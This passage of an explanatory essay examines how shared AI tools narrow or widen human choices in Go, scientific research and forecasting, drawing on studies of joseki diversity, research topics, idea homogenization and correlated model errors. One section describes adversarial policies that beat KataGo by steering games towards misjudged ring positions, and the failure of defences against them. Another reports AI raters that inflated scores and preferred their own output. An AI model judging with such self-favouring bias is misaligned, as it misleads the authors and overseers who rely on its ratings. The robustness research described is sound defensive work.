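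The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation between trends over the same decades. Databases, opening theory and the size of komi were also changing. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a 2026 review, concludes more cautiously that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate the effect of the model from the effect of the channels through which its advice arrives.

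AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it arrived at opening moves much like those that humans preferred. This is one reason to think that players had narrowed their choices to good ones. It supports the broad families of openings, but not every joseki within them.

### What each study measured

| Study | What counts as a choice | What the researchers compared it with | Change after the programs arrived |
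|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | The move at which the whole game becomes new | All earlier games since 1950 | It comes earlier |
| Choi and colleagues | Eight moves in one corner | Other games of the same year | Effective number falls from about 200 to 20 |
| Beheim | The first two moves on the board | Other games of the same year | Diversity rises slightly from its 2012 low |

All three results can be true at once. Suppose two games, one from 2010 and one from 2019, both begin with stones on the same 4-4 points. Beheim counts them as the same opening. If the 2019 players then follow a corner sequence that a program recommends, the change appears only in the count of joseki. Beheim's own data on common continuations up to the seventh move show a trace of this change. The continuations that follow the two 4-4 stones multiplied in the internet years and became fewer again after AlphaGo.

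Players can use fewer patterns and still play new games, because each game combines patterns from four corners. If players choose evenly among 200 patterns in each corner, there are 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, combinations. With 20 patterns there are still 160,000, more than the number of games in Beheim's collection, even ignoring the order in which the players fill the corners. Most games will therefore become new at some point even if every corner looks familiar.

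The number of combinations does not explain why games became new *earlier*. For that, players had to abandon old sequences, which they can do as a group. The first professional to play a program's joseki on move seven departs from every earlier game. Hundreds of others may then adopt the same joseki, and for a while many of their games will also count as early departures, because the stones elsewhere on the board differ. As games that combine the new joseki with the common openings enter the records, the novelty score should fall again. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, so they cannot show whether it has.

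### More thought in the middle game

Choi and colleagues found that players now spend less time on joseki and more on the later stages, which they cannot prepare. Counting sequences cannot show whether the variety has moved there too, since almost every middle-game position is unique.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on each other. The researchers placed an extra stone at random, recorded how KataGo's predictions of who would end up owning each point shifted, and repeated this many times. Two groups of stones, or a group and a disputed area, received a strong link if they lay close together and their predictions tended to shift at the same time. The researchers call the strength of the whole network (the largest eigenvalue of the table of links) tension. When tension is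 high, players can hardly settle one fight without affecting others.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It started to rise in 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals now come close to Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. Their errors still multiply in the late middle game as fights accumulate, while the programs' errors hardly increase.

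So professionals seem to play more complicated games than before, even though their corners look alike. Cerioli and colleagues present this as something professionals learned from AI. That is reasonable for the years after 2016, but the rise began when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so part of it must have another cause. High tension also doesn't imply high diversity, since every player could be complicating the game in a similar way.

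### Training with the blue spot

The player Hu Yuqing told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that nearly all professionals and strong amateurs prepare their openings and review their games with AI. Shin Jin-seo spends most of his waking hours with KataGo when preparing for a match. According to Michelle Kim, a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that 37.5 per cent of Shin's moves matched AI's choices, against an average of 28.5 per cent for all players in the study.

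These percentages are easy to overinterpret, because the strongest player would probably find the program's move most often even if nobody had copied anything. They also depend on which moves are counted. Professionals since 1950 matched KataGo about 40 per cent of the time in Shin and colleagues' data, more often than Shin Jin-seo does, but those data cover only the first 60 moves. Comparing the same player's early and late moves, before and after 2017, would be a better test for copying.

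Ke Jie, one of the first players to borrow from AlphaGo, complained in 2021 about seeing the same openings again and again. He called it "very tiring and painful to watch". Lee, who retired in 2019, compares the new way of learning to copying from an answer key. The late Chinese champion Nie Weiping, who had installed an AI training system in his school, warned students that relying on it too much would make their openings alike. These complaints are consistent with the joseki counts. A player may also regret that an opening no longer expresses anything about the person who chose it, a loss the counts don't measure.

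Other professionals say the same programs help players who were once shut out of elite training. For decades, ambitious players learned by studying with the top men, and the Go scholar Nam Chi-hyung told Michelle Kim that women never had that access. Now they can study with the same program as everyone else. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. In 2024 Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs as the only woman taking part. She says that checking the leading men's games with AI showed her how often they make mistakes.

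Two careers are too few to show a trend, and ratings of men and women before and after 2017 would be better evidence. Access to a program is also less useful to players who cannot interpret it. Hu thinks AI is of little use to amateurs below a certain level because it gives win rates and recommended moves without reasons. Nam says that even top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the moves they imitate.

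A match in July 2026 showed how far imitation can fall short. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, and had five hours for each game while the program had 20 seconds a move. KataGo's early play surprised him in the first game, which he lost. He said afterwards that everything he had prepared was useless after two moves, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He won the other two games, the last by 11.5 points (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026). Such wins are uncommon. An interview in Lantz's *go lives* says that FineArt, another leading program, usually wins around 90 per cent of such games against professionals, although those are casual games at a minute a move.

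### A weakness that years of study did not reveal

KataGo had been in use for three years when researchers found that it could lose to a much weaker opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how they trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker learned to steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, without learning to play Go well. The attacker won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 network, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level.

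The weakness is that KataGo can treat a closed ring of stones as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. Humans can exploit this too. In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, as Choi Seung-woo reported in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*.

Professionals had been analysing their games with KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the flaw. Other strong Go programs shared it, an example of correlated errors, so checking with one of them would often not have exposed it either. Rings of this kind seldom arise unless somebody aims for them, so the flaw probably did professionals little harm. But a player who met one while studying with KataGo and trusted its estimate would have learned something false. The quality index of Shin and colleagues would also have been wrong in such a position,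 giving a lower score to a human who saw the danger and defended against it.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that remedy and two others:

- **Training on examples of the flaw.** The updated KataGo held up well against the original attacker. A retrained attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at a very high search setting, using a larger ring. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in an earlier network.
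- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 per cent of games at a moderate search setting.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's usual design with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It fell to ring attacks too.

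The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched longer, but none of them removed the flaw. Variants of the attack look nearly the same to a human, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. The programs learned to handle the variants they had encountered but failed on slightly different ones.

Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the problem lies in how these programs learn, which is by playing against themselves. The opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way, so nothing leads it to aim for a position that both misjudge, and the mistake lasts through millions of games without being exploited.

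## Scientific research with shared AI tools

Scientists can now consult an AI model when they choose a problem, review the literature, form a hypothesis, prove a theorem or referee a colleague's work, and some systems carry a project from the first idea to a finished paper. AI's influence is harder to trace in science than in Go. Go players leave a record of every move, so a new corner pattern is visible within months, but a scientific paper rarely states whether an AI model suggested its question.

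The clearest figures on scientists' use of AI concern writing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely each paper's language resembles AI-assisted prose. In PubMed Central, a large archive of mostly biomedical papers, the average rose from 0.05 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to 0.19 in 2025. Help with prose need not affect what people study, but Zheng and colleagues cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who used AI for writing were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than the rest to use it for other research tasks, such as searching for information and framing ideas. Doctoral students and early-career academics are the heaviest users of AI, and they too use it mainly for writing, according to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*. These figures do not show which models people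 consult.

### Papers that use AI

The largest study of AI and the range of research mostly concerns older tools. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI methods. It identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Measured against experts' labels, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means it missed no papers and wrongly included none.

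Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others. AI users may already have had better laboratories or more ambition. The advantage in output and citations persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully establish the cause.

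To measure the range of topics, they had another model turn each title and abstract into a point pᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions, where similar papers lie close together. For a sample of n papers they then calculated

knowledge extent = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, with c = (1/n) Σ pᵢ

The median distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the paper farthest from it was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers spanned a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields, and they concentrated more on particular problems.

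The paper's abstract describes this as AI shrinking the volume of topics studied by 4.63 per cent. The figure is a distance, so it does not mean that one topic in twenty has disappeared. It also compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Science as a whole narrows only if AI papers replace more varied work, rather than adding to what scientists would have done anyway.

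A shared adviser is also an unlikely cause, because few of these tools give advice. The most common were methods such as support vector machines, which sort cases into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. Large language models ranked eighth. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers are concentrated in areas with plentiful data, so scientists may have converged because the same datasets attracted them. The method could also add to the measured convergence, because it compares papers by their abstracts, and abstracts that mention neural networks share some vocabulary. A comparison with papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would show how much this matters. The method also counts scientists who ask a chatbot for a research question as non-users if they don't mention it.

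The study's other main result is that follow-on engagement, or how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other, was 22 per cent lower when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" of papers that cite a popular result without building on one another. A less worrying possibility is that the citing papers are on more varied subjects. In the study's data, papers that cite an AI paper cover a 3.46 per cent wider range of topics than papers that cite a non-AI paper. Cardiologists and geologists who adopt the same method will both cite it, but they have little reason to cite each other.

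They also suspect duplicated work. Among papers that cite the same source, the closest pair that don't cite each other are 76.51 per cent closer together than the closest pair that do. But the sample contained about ten times as many pairs that don't cite each other, and the smallest distance in a larger sample will usually be smaller anyway.

### Scientists who range more widely

Zheng and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction when they followed the careers of 775,323 scientists. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, 15.6 per cent above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5 per cent published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022. The scientists whose prose showed the strongest signs of AI were already more exploratory than others before ChatGPT, and the gap then widened. AI may have helped them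 explore, or exploratory scientists may be quicker to adopt it.

Scientists can each work in more fields and still become more alike. If a biologist and an engineer both start to work in both fields, each covers twice as many fields as before, but their work has become more similar. The researchers therefore also looked at science as a whole. After 2022, papers in the major fields became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics, and scientists who left their own field spread more evenly across the others. This is evidence against a general narrowing, although the end of the rush into Covid research could explain part of it. As with the Najdorf in chess, the result may also depend on how finely the work is categorized, because two papers on different topics can use the same approach and two on the same topic can test different hypotheses.

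AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best example of a shared tool that drew researchers towards neglected subjects. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Hill and Stein have so far found no such shift in early drug development.

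This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation for narrowing, which is that researchers go where the data are. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, but everyone who looks up the same protein starts from the same predicted structure. Researchers studied a wider variety of proteins while depending more on one source, much as chess players vary their openings after checking them with the same engine.

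### Better ideas that look alike

Experiments can isolate how a model's advice affects people's ideas. In the best-known one, by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model and others could not. The 600 people who evaluated the 293 stories found those written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas also resembled one another more. University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* points out that writers who get better ratings with AI have a reason to keep using it, even if the pool of stories becomes less novel.

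*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a more extreme case, in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without AI was unique, but 94 per cent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment, the group's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with a tool that did not use AI, although each participant's own ideas were about as varied with either. A scientist who gets ten different suggestions from a model therefore can't tell from their variety that a rival laboratory got the same ten.

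*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that diversity declined as more people adopted the same AI agent, while the quality of individual work improved.

The loss of variety differs between models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026) compares AI and human ideas for student products costing less than $50. Judged by people's willingness to buy, AI ideas were seven times more likely than human ones to rank in the top tenth, but they were less varied. Newer models produced more variety than older ones, though still less than people. Several techniques, including changing the prompts and pooling ideas from different companies' models, brought variety almost up to the human level.

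### Asking a second model

Researchers disagree about whether a second model adds much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means the same. When one model answered a request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, although both came from the Qwen family.

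Any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, which may partly explain these high numbers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

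They also checked the most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time, by reading what the answers meant. The 15 newer models tested compared time to a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all answers, including those that offered several metaphors, and 1.9 among those that gave only one. The answers are concentrated, but many people might also compare time to a river.

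In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 frontier models from four developers the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. They calculated the effective number of distinct hypotheses, counting near-duplicates as partly the same. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones, and ten from ten models counted as 3.6. For the biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

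This experiment also lacks a human comparison, and hypotheses that extend the same paper are bound to overlap. But that overlap affects the results from one model and from ten alike, so the small difference between them is still informative. Consulting nine more models gives a researcher less than one additional idea. Bisht and colleagues attribute this to the last stage of training, in which developers adjust models to give answers that human raters prefer. Overlapping training data could have the same effect, and their experiment does not distinguish between the two causes.

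### Scientists and models on the same task

In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) compared 25 language models with 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students. Each had to predict which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of women among its authors, go together with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to offer a theory to explain why. The study scored the predictions against a statistical analysis of a large collection of papers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

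| Prediction | Average model | Average scientist | All models pooled | All scientists pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Gender, single features | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

For single features, the average model predicted at least as well as the average scientist, but the scientists' pooled predictions were better than the models', though the difference for gender could be due to chance. The scientists' predictions varied more, so more of their errors cancelled out. For pairs of features, the scientists again gained more from pooling, but their individual predictions were so much less accurate that the models' pooled predictions were still better. That difference could also be due to chance.

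The theories differed even more than the predictions. A clustering program placed 92 to 100 per cent of the models' explanations in a common core, compared with 10 to 32 per cent of the scientists'. People and models also missed some of the same things. Only 18 of the 98 participants recognised that the share of female authors helps to predict whether a paper discusses race.

Li and colleagues compared scientists to AI models, but did not compare scientists who use models to scientists who don't. Experts may reject most of what a model suggests, so their theories may lose little variety. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of a group of scientists access to the same model before they all write their theories.

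*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a whole research community. Six language models, none of them a frontier model, wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computing, using only literature published through 2025. The researchers compared these proposals with papers that people published in the same areas from January to August 2026. They split each idea into parts, such as the problem, the motivation and the approach, and scored how much of it was not repeated in any similar document from the same group. Rarer kinds of match carried more weight.

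The human papers scored 84 to 88 per cent. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given only the area and had to find its own topics, its proposals scored 13 to 19 per cent. The true gap may be larger, because there were thousands of human papers and only 300 proposals in each AI group, which gave the human papers more chances to repeat each other. Assigning topics helped a great deal, raising K2 Horizon, the most varied model, from 38–66 per cent to 77–83 per cent. Much of the repetition therefore arises when a model chooses what to study. Scientists who bring their own question to a model probably risk less convergence than those who ask it for one.

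The proposals seldom matched what people did next. They matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 proposals and papers, without knowing which were which, to see whether the models had found good ideas that people had missed. They gave proposals unlike any human paper 47 out of 100 for expected success, proposals that resembled a paper 54, and the papers themselves about 70. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

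That is probably true on average, but the test favours the papers, because their ideas had already worked and nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also guessed that AI had written the proposal in 86 per cent of the proposal reviews, which may have lowered the marks. Specialists can also misjudge an unfamiliar idea, as the Go commentators did with AlphaGo's 37th move. Carrying out a random sample of the unusual proposals would be a fairer test, but an expensive one.

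### When the referee uses a model too

Peer review determines which ideas get published, so a shared model can have more influence in refereeing than in brainstorming. Zhong and colleagues mention a conference at which AI systems served as both authors and reviewers. If an author asks a model which of five ideas is best, and a referee asks the same model whether the resulting paper is good, the second opinion adds little to the first.

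Models also have faults as judges. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a programming experiment in which AI raters inflated scores and preferred their own output. Zhong and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges disagreed with experts about novelty and rated unsound ideas as sound.

The social science experiment shows how such a fault could make research more alike. A language model and two senior academics rated the theories without knowing who had written them, and their scores agreed closely (correlation 0.82). Both preferred the AI theories. The model gave higher marks to theories with more causal paths, but these predicted the data no better than simple ones. If many journals relied on a model that scored theories this way, authors would learn to add paths. Switching back to human referees might not help, since the two academics largely agreed with the model.

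Human referees are often inconsistent, which is unfair to authors but gives an unusual paper several chances, since one journal's referee may like a paper that another's rejected. If referees all consult the same model, every journal could reject a paper that the model underrates. The rating experiments make this risk plausible, but they used ideas, theories and code rather than real submissions.

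### Routes that specialists had not tried

AI has also led scientists to ideas they would have dismissed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. In one, an algorithm devised quantum optics experiments that seemed impossible at first but that researchers later validated. Since the collection includes only surprises, it cannot show how common they are. Dharna and colleagues argue that systems trained by reward, such as AlphaGo, can create knowledge that no human had. Such systems can depart from human habits because they learn from results. A language model that suggests a hypothesis usually has no result to learn from until someone runs the experiment.

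Other systems are designed to find what people would miss. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a model, trained on papers and on networks of authors, that can predict hypotheses individual scientists are unlikely to reach because they don't know the right people or literature. It also reports an experiment in which three AI agents joined the first generation of a group of players and introduced a strategy that only one in 600 people had found alone. The strategy persisted through four later, all-human generations.

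The review's main argument is that variety depends on the mixture of people and machines. In one experiment, networks of AI agents that rewrote each other's stories began with more diversity than human or mixed networks, but the mixed networks eventually overtook them. The agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved the storyline. In a search task, models working without people settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds. Groups in which people and models took turns did better than either alone and kept more variety than the models did.

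These results limit what we can conclude from the brick-and-fan experiment, because its participants never saw each other's ideas, whereas scientists do and have reasons to move away from what others have published. Still, stories and search games are very different from laboratory research. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* is closer to real research. It had AI agents carry out whole empirical studies, and its subtitle describes them as "methodologically diverse" (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026).

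### Why research differs from chess

A chess engine can compare any two moves because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Research questions have no common outcome like this. Bisht and colleagues argue that choosing one requires judging its importance, its feasibility and what the field needs, and that people tend to rely on the measurable part alone. In their example, a model can rank candidate solid electrolytes for batteries by how well they conduct ions, but someone still has to decide whether conductivity is the main obstacle or whether stability or ease of manufacturing matters more.

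Mathematicians who all use one model to find proofs can avoid sharing its mistakes by using proof checkers. But a checker doesn't assess which theorems are worth proving, so their choices of what to prove could still converge.

Science also has worse records of failure than chess. When a chess opening fails, the game stays in the database for everyone to study. According to Bisht and colleagues, several laboratories may test a family of electrolytes and drop it without anyone publishing the result. Those failures are then missing from the data of a model trained on published papers.

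One worry is that AI models will keep recommending the two best-known families of solid battery electrolytes, LLZO and NASICON, even if an obscure material is better than both. If every laboratory follows the advice, nobody will make the better material, so no measurement will contradict the models, and the next models will learn from even more papers about the familiar families. This is why some theorists think a scientific community should continue rival lines of research for a time, even when one looks best.

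A chess player who finds a good neglected move can benefit from it in the next game, as Edwards did with the bishop move that engines had rated poorly. A scientist can benefit too, since being first brings credit, but may need years of work and has to convince colleagues. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that established theory ruled out for crystals. He met hostility for several years and received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. AI played no part in the consensus he faced, but Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded his observation as well.

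## Forecasting with a few language models

Forecasting is easier to check than research because every question eventually gets an answer. On Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, one question in 2025 was whether the messaging company Discord would announce plans for a stock market listing before July. Discord did not, so forecasters who had given an announcement a low probability scored well. The site also combines everyone's forecasts into a community prediction, which is usually more accurate than the typical individual because people's errors partly cancel out. If many forecasters ask the same AI model, they may make the same errors, which would not cancel out.

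### How averaging reduces error

Suppose N economists forecast next year's inflation. Over many years, each economist's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two economists have correlation ρ. The error of their average forecast then has variance

σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 100 forecasts has a hundredth of the variance of a single forecast. If ρ = 1, the average is no better than one forecast. Between these extremes, the group does as well as some smaller number of independent forecasters, as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed. With equal variances and correlations, this effective number is

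N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of the average of 100 forecasts | Effective number of forecasters | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ² | 100 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.208σ² | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 0.772σ² | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The effective number of forecasters can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people join. At a correlation of 0.2, the first ten forecasters are worth 3.6 independent ones, and the next 90 add only 1.2. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes how surprisingly little another correlated expert usually adds. The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If everyone tends to guess too high, averaging doesn't remove that bias.

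High correlations between errors are normal among human experts. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States from 1968 to 2023. Averaging more and more of their forecasts reduced the mean squared error to about 80 per cent of an individual's for economic growth and 60 per cent for inflation. Most of the gain came from the first five to ten forecasters. In the formula, this ratio approaches ρ as N grows, so the economists' errors correlated at about 0.8 and 0.6. Their errors were correlated even without a shared AI model because they read the same statistics and the same recessions surprised them.

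Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, found that people's estimates became more similar when they could see each other's answers, which can make the crowd less accurate. An AI model could make forecasts more similar even among people who never see each other's, because each of them privately gets a similar number from it.

### Three models and 568 questions

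Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how closely errors agree across OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model read the title and background of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known, and had to answer each with a single probability and no reasoning. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0.

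The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The other two pairs of models had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, and the mean across all three pairs was 0.77. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but excluding 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence raised the mean only to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and puts their effective number at about 1.3. The formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of such models. The models also shared a bias toward yes, overestimating its probability by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

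All three models are several generations old. The set-up also differed from real AI forecasting, in which a program searches for news and calls a model many times before producing a forecast.

### What a correlation of 0.77 means

Each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so the errors of any two forecasters will correlate even if their forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people who have never met forecast a series of coin tosses, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. Both stay near 0.5, and for the next toss one says 0.48 and the other 0.53. Their errors are −0.52 and −0.47 if the coin lands heads, and +0.48 and +0.53 if it lands tails. The two errors always have the same sign and nearly the same size.

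The outcome of a fair coin toss has a variance of 0.25. If each person's forecasts vary independently around 0.5 with variance s², the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + s²)

With a standard deviation of five percentage points, the correlation is 0.99. It stays high even if both people forecast every toss by picking a random number between 0 and 1. In that case s² is 1/12 and their errors correlate at 0.75, almost exactly the figure for the three models.

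Real questions are more predictable than coin tosses, so the outcome accounts for less of the error. It still accounts for some, because a surprise makes all forecasters wrong together. The figure of 0.77 therefore has to be compared with the figure for two people on the same questions.

For comparison, Spiro uses a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, a range taken from earlier research on other questions. The crowd's results suggest that this is too low here. The Metaculus community had an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.084, where 0 is perfect, and every question had at least 20 forecasters. If their errors correlated at 0.3, then by the formula a crowd of 20 would have about a third of an individual's error. The typical individual would then have scored 0.25, the same as answering 50 per cent every time. A larger crowd or a lower correlation would imply even worse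 individual scores.

If individuals instead scored 0.12, their errors would correlate at about 0.7, close to the models' figure. This calculation is rough because the community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, not a plain average. Computing the correlation for pairs of individual Metaculus users would show whether their errors correlate as strongly as the models' do.

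Another approach is to measure disagreement without the outcome. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean

Suppose two models say 60 and 80 per cent and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 0.1 from their mean of 0.7, so the last term is 0.01 and the squared error of the average forecast is 0.09.

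The three models disagreed more than the word "oracle" suggests. They scored 0.175 on average, and the best of them, Claude, scored 0.161. The identity, applied to Spiro's published scores, biases and correlations, implies that the average of all three forecasts would have scored about 0.15 and that the models were typically about 16 percentage points from their mean. The average would have beaten Claude alone but still done far worse than the human crowd.

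### Did the models pull the crowd?

Shared errors in the models affect the crowd only if people take the models' advice. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community prediction before November with the first one after 1 February 2023, and estimated how far the community had moved towards the models' forecasts, after allowing for movement towards the eventual outcome.

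The models moved the crowd's forecast an estimated 2.3 per cent of the distance towards their own, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.3 per cent. If the crowd's forecast was 40 per cent and the models' was 70, the models would have raised the crowd's by 0.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.2. With so few questions, the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

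The test is weaker still because the second reading came two months after ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasters can have relied on it and the three models in the study did not exist yet. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to models that were much less accurate than their own crowd. Spiro found no change in the variance of community predictions either, but that is variance across questions and does not measure how far individuals disagreed on the same question.

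People and models may also share errors because models learn from what people write and could naturally pick up common misjudgments. Before ChatGPT, the human crowd overestimated the chance of yes most on technology questions, by 25 percentage points, and the models later did exactly the same. Across five topics, the human and model biases correlated at 0.87. Five topics are too few to prove much, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. If models do pick up people's misjudgments, a forecaster who checks a hunch with a model may get the same mistake back as what looks like an independent opinion.

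### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of the shared outcome by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. They counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose at random among three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

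Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70 per cent of the people who miss a question choose one wrong option, 20 per cent choose another and 10 per cent choose the third, any two of them will agree 54 per cent of the time even if they answer independently. Kim and colleagues did not test people, so it is unknown how much more often models agree than people do.

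On the Stanford leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more. The researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies would agree about 74 per cent of the time if each were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One reason could be that accurate models mostly miss questions that are very hard or have a wrong answer key. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

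Models from different companies can make nearly identical mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme answers and removed a general tendency for errors to depend on the size of the true value. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. The researchers found that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation, but they could not separate the effect of similar training texts from that of the questions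 themselves.

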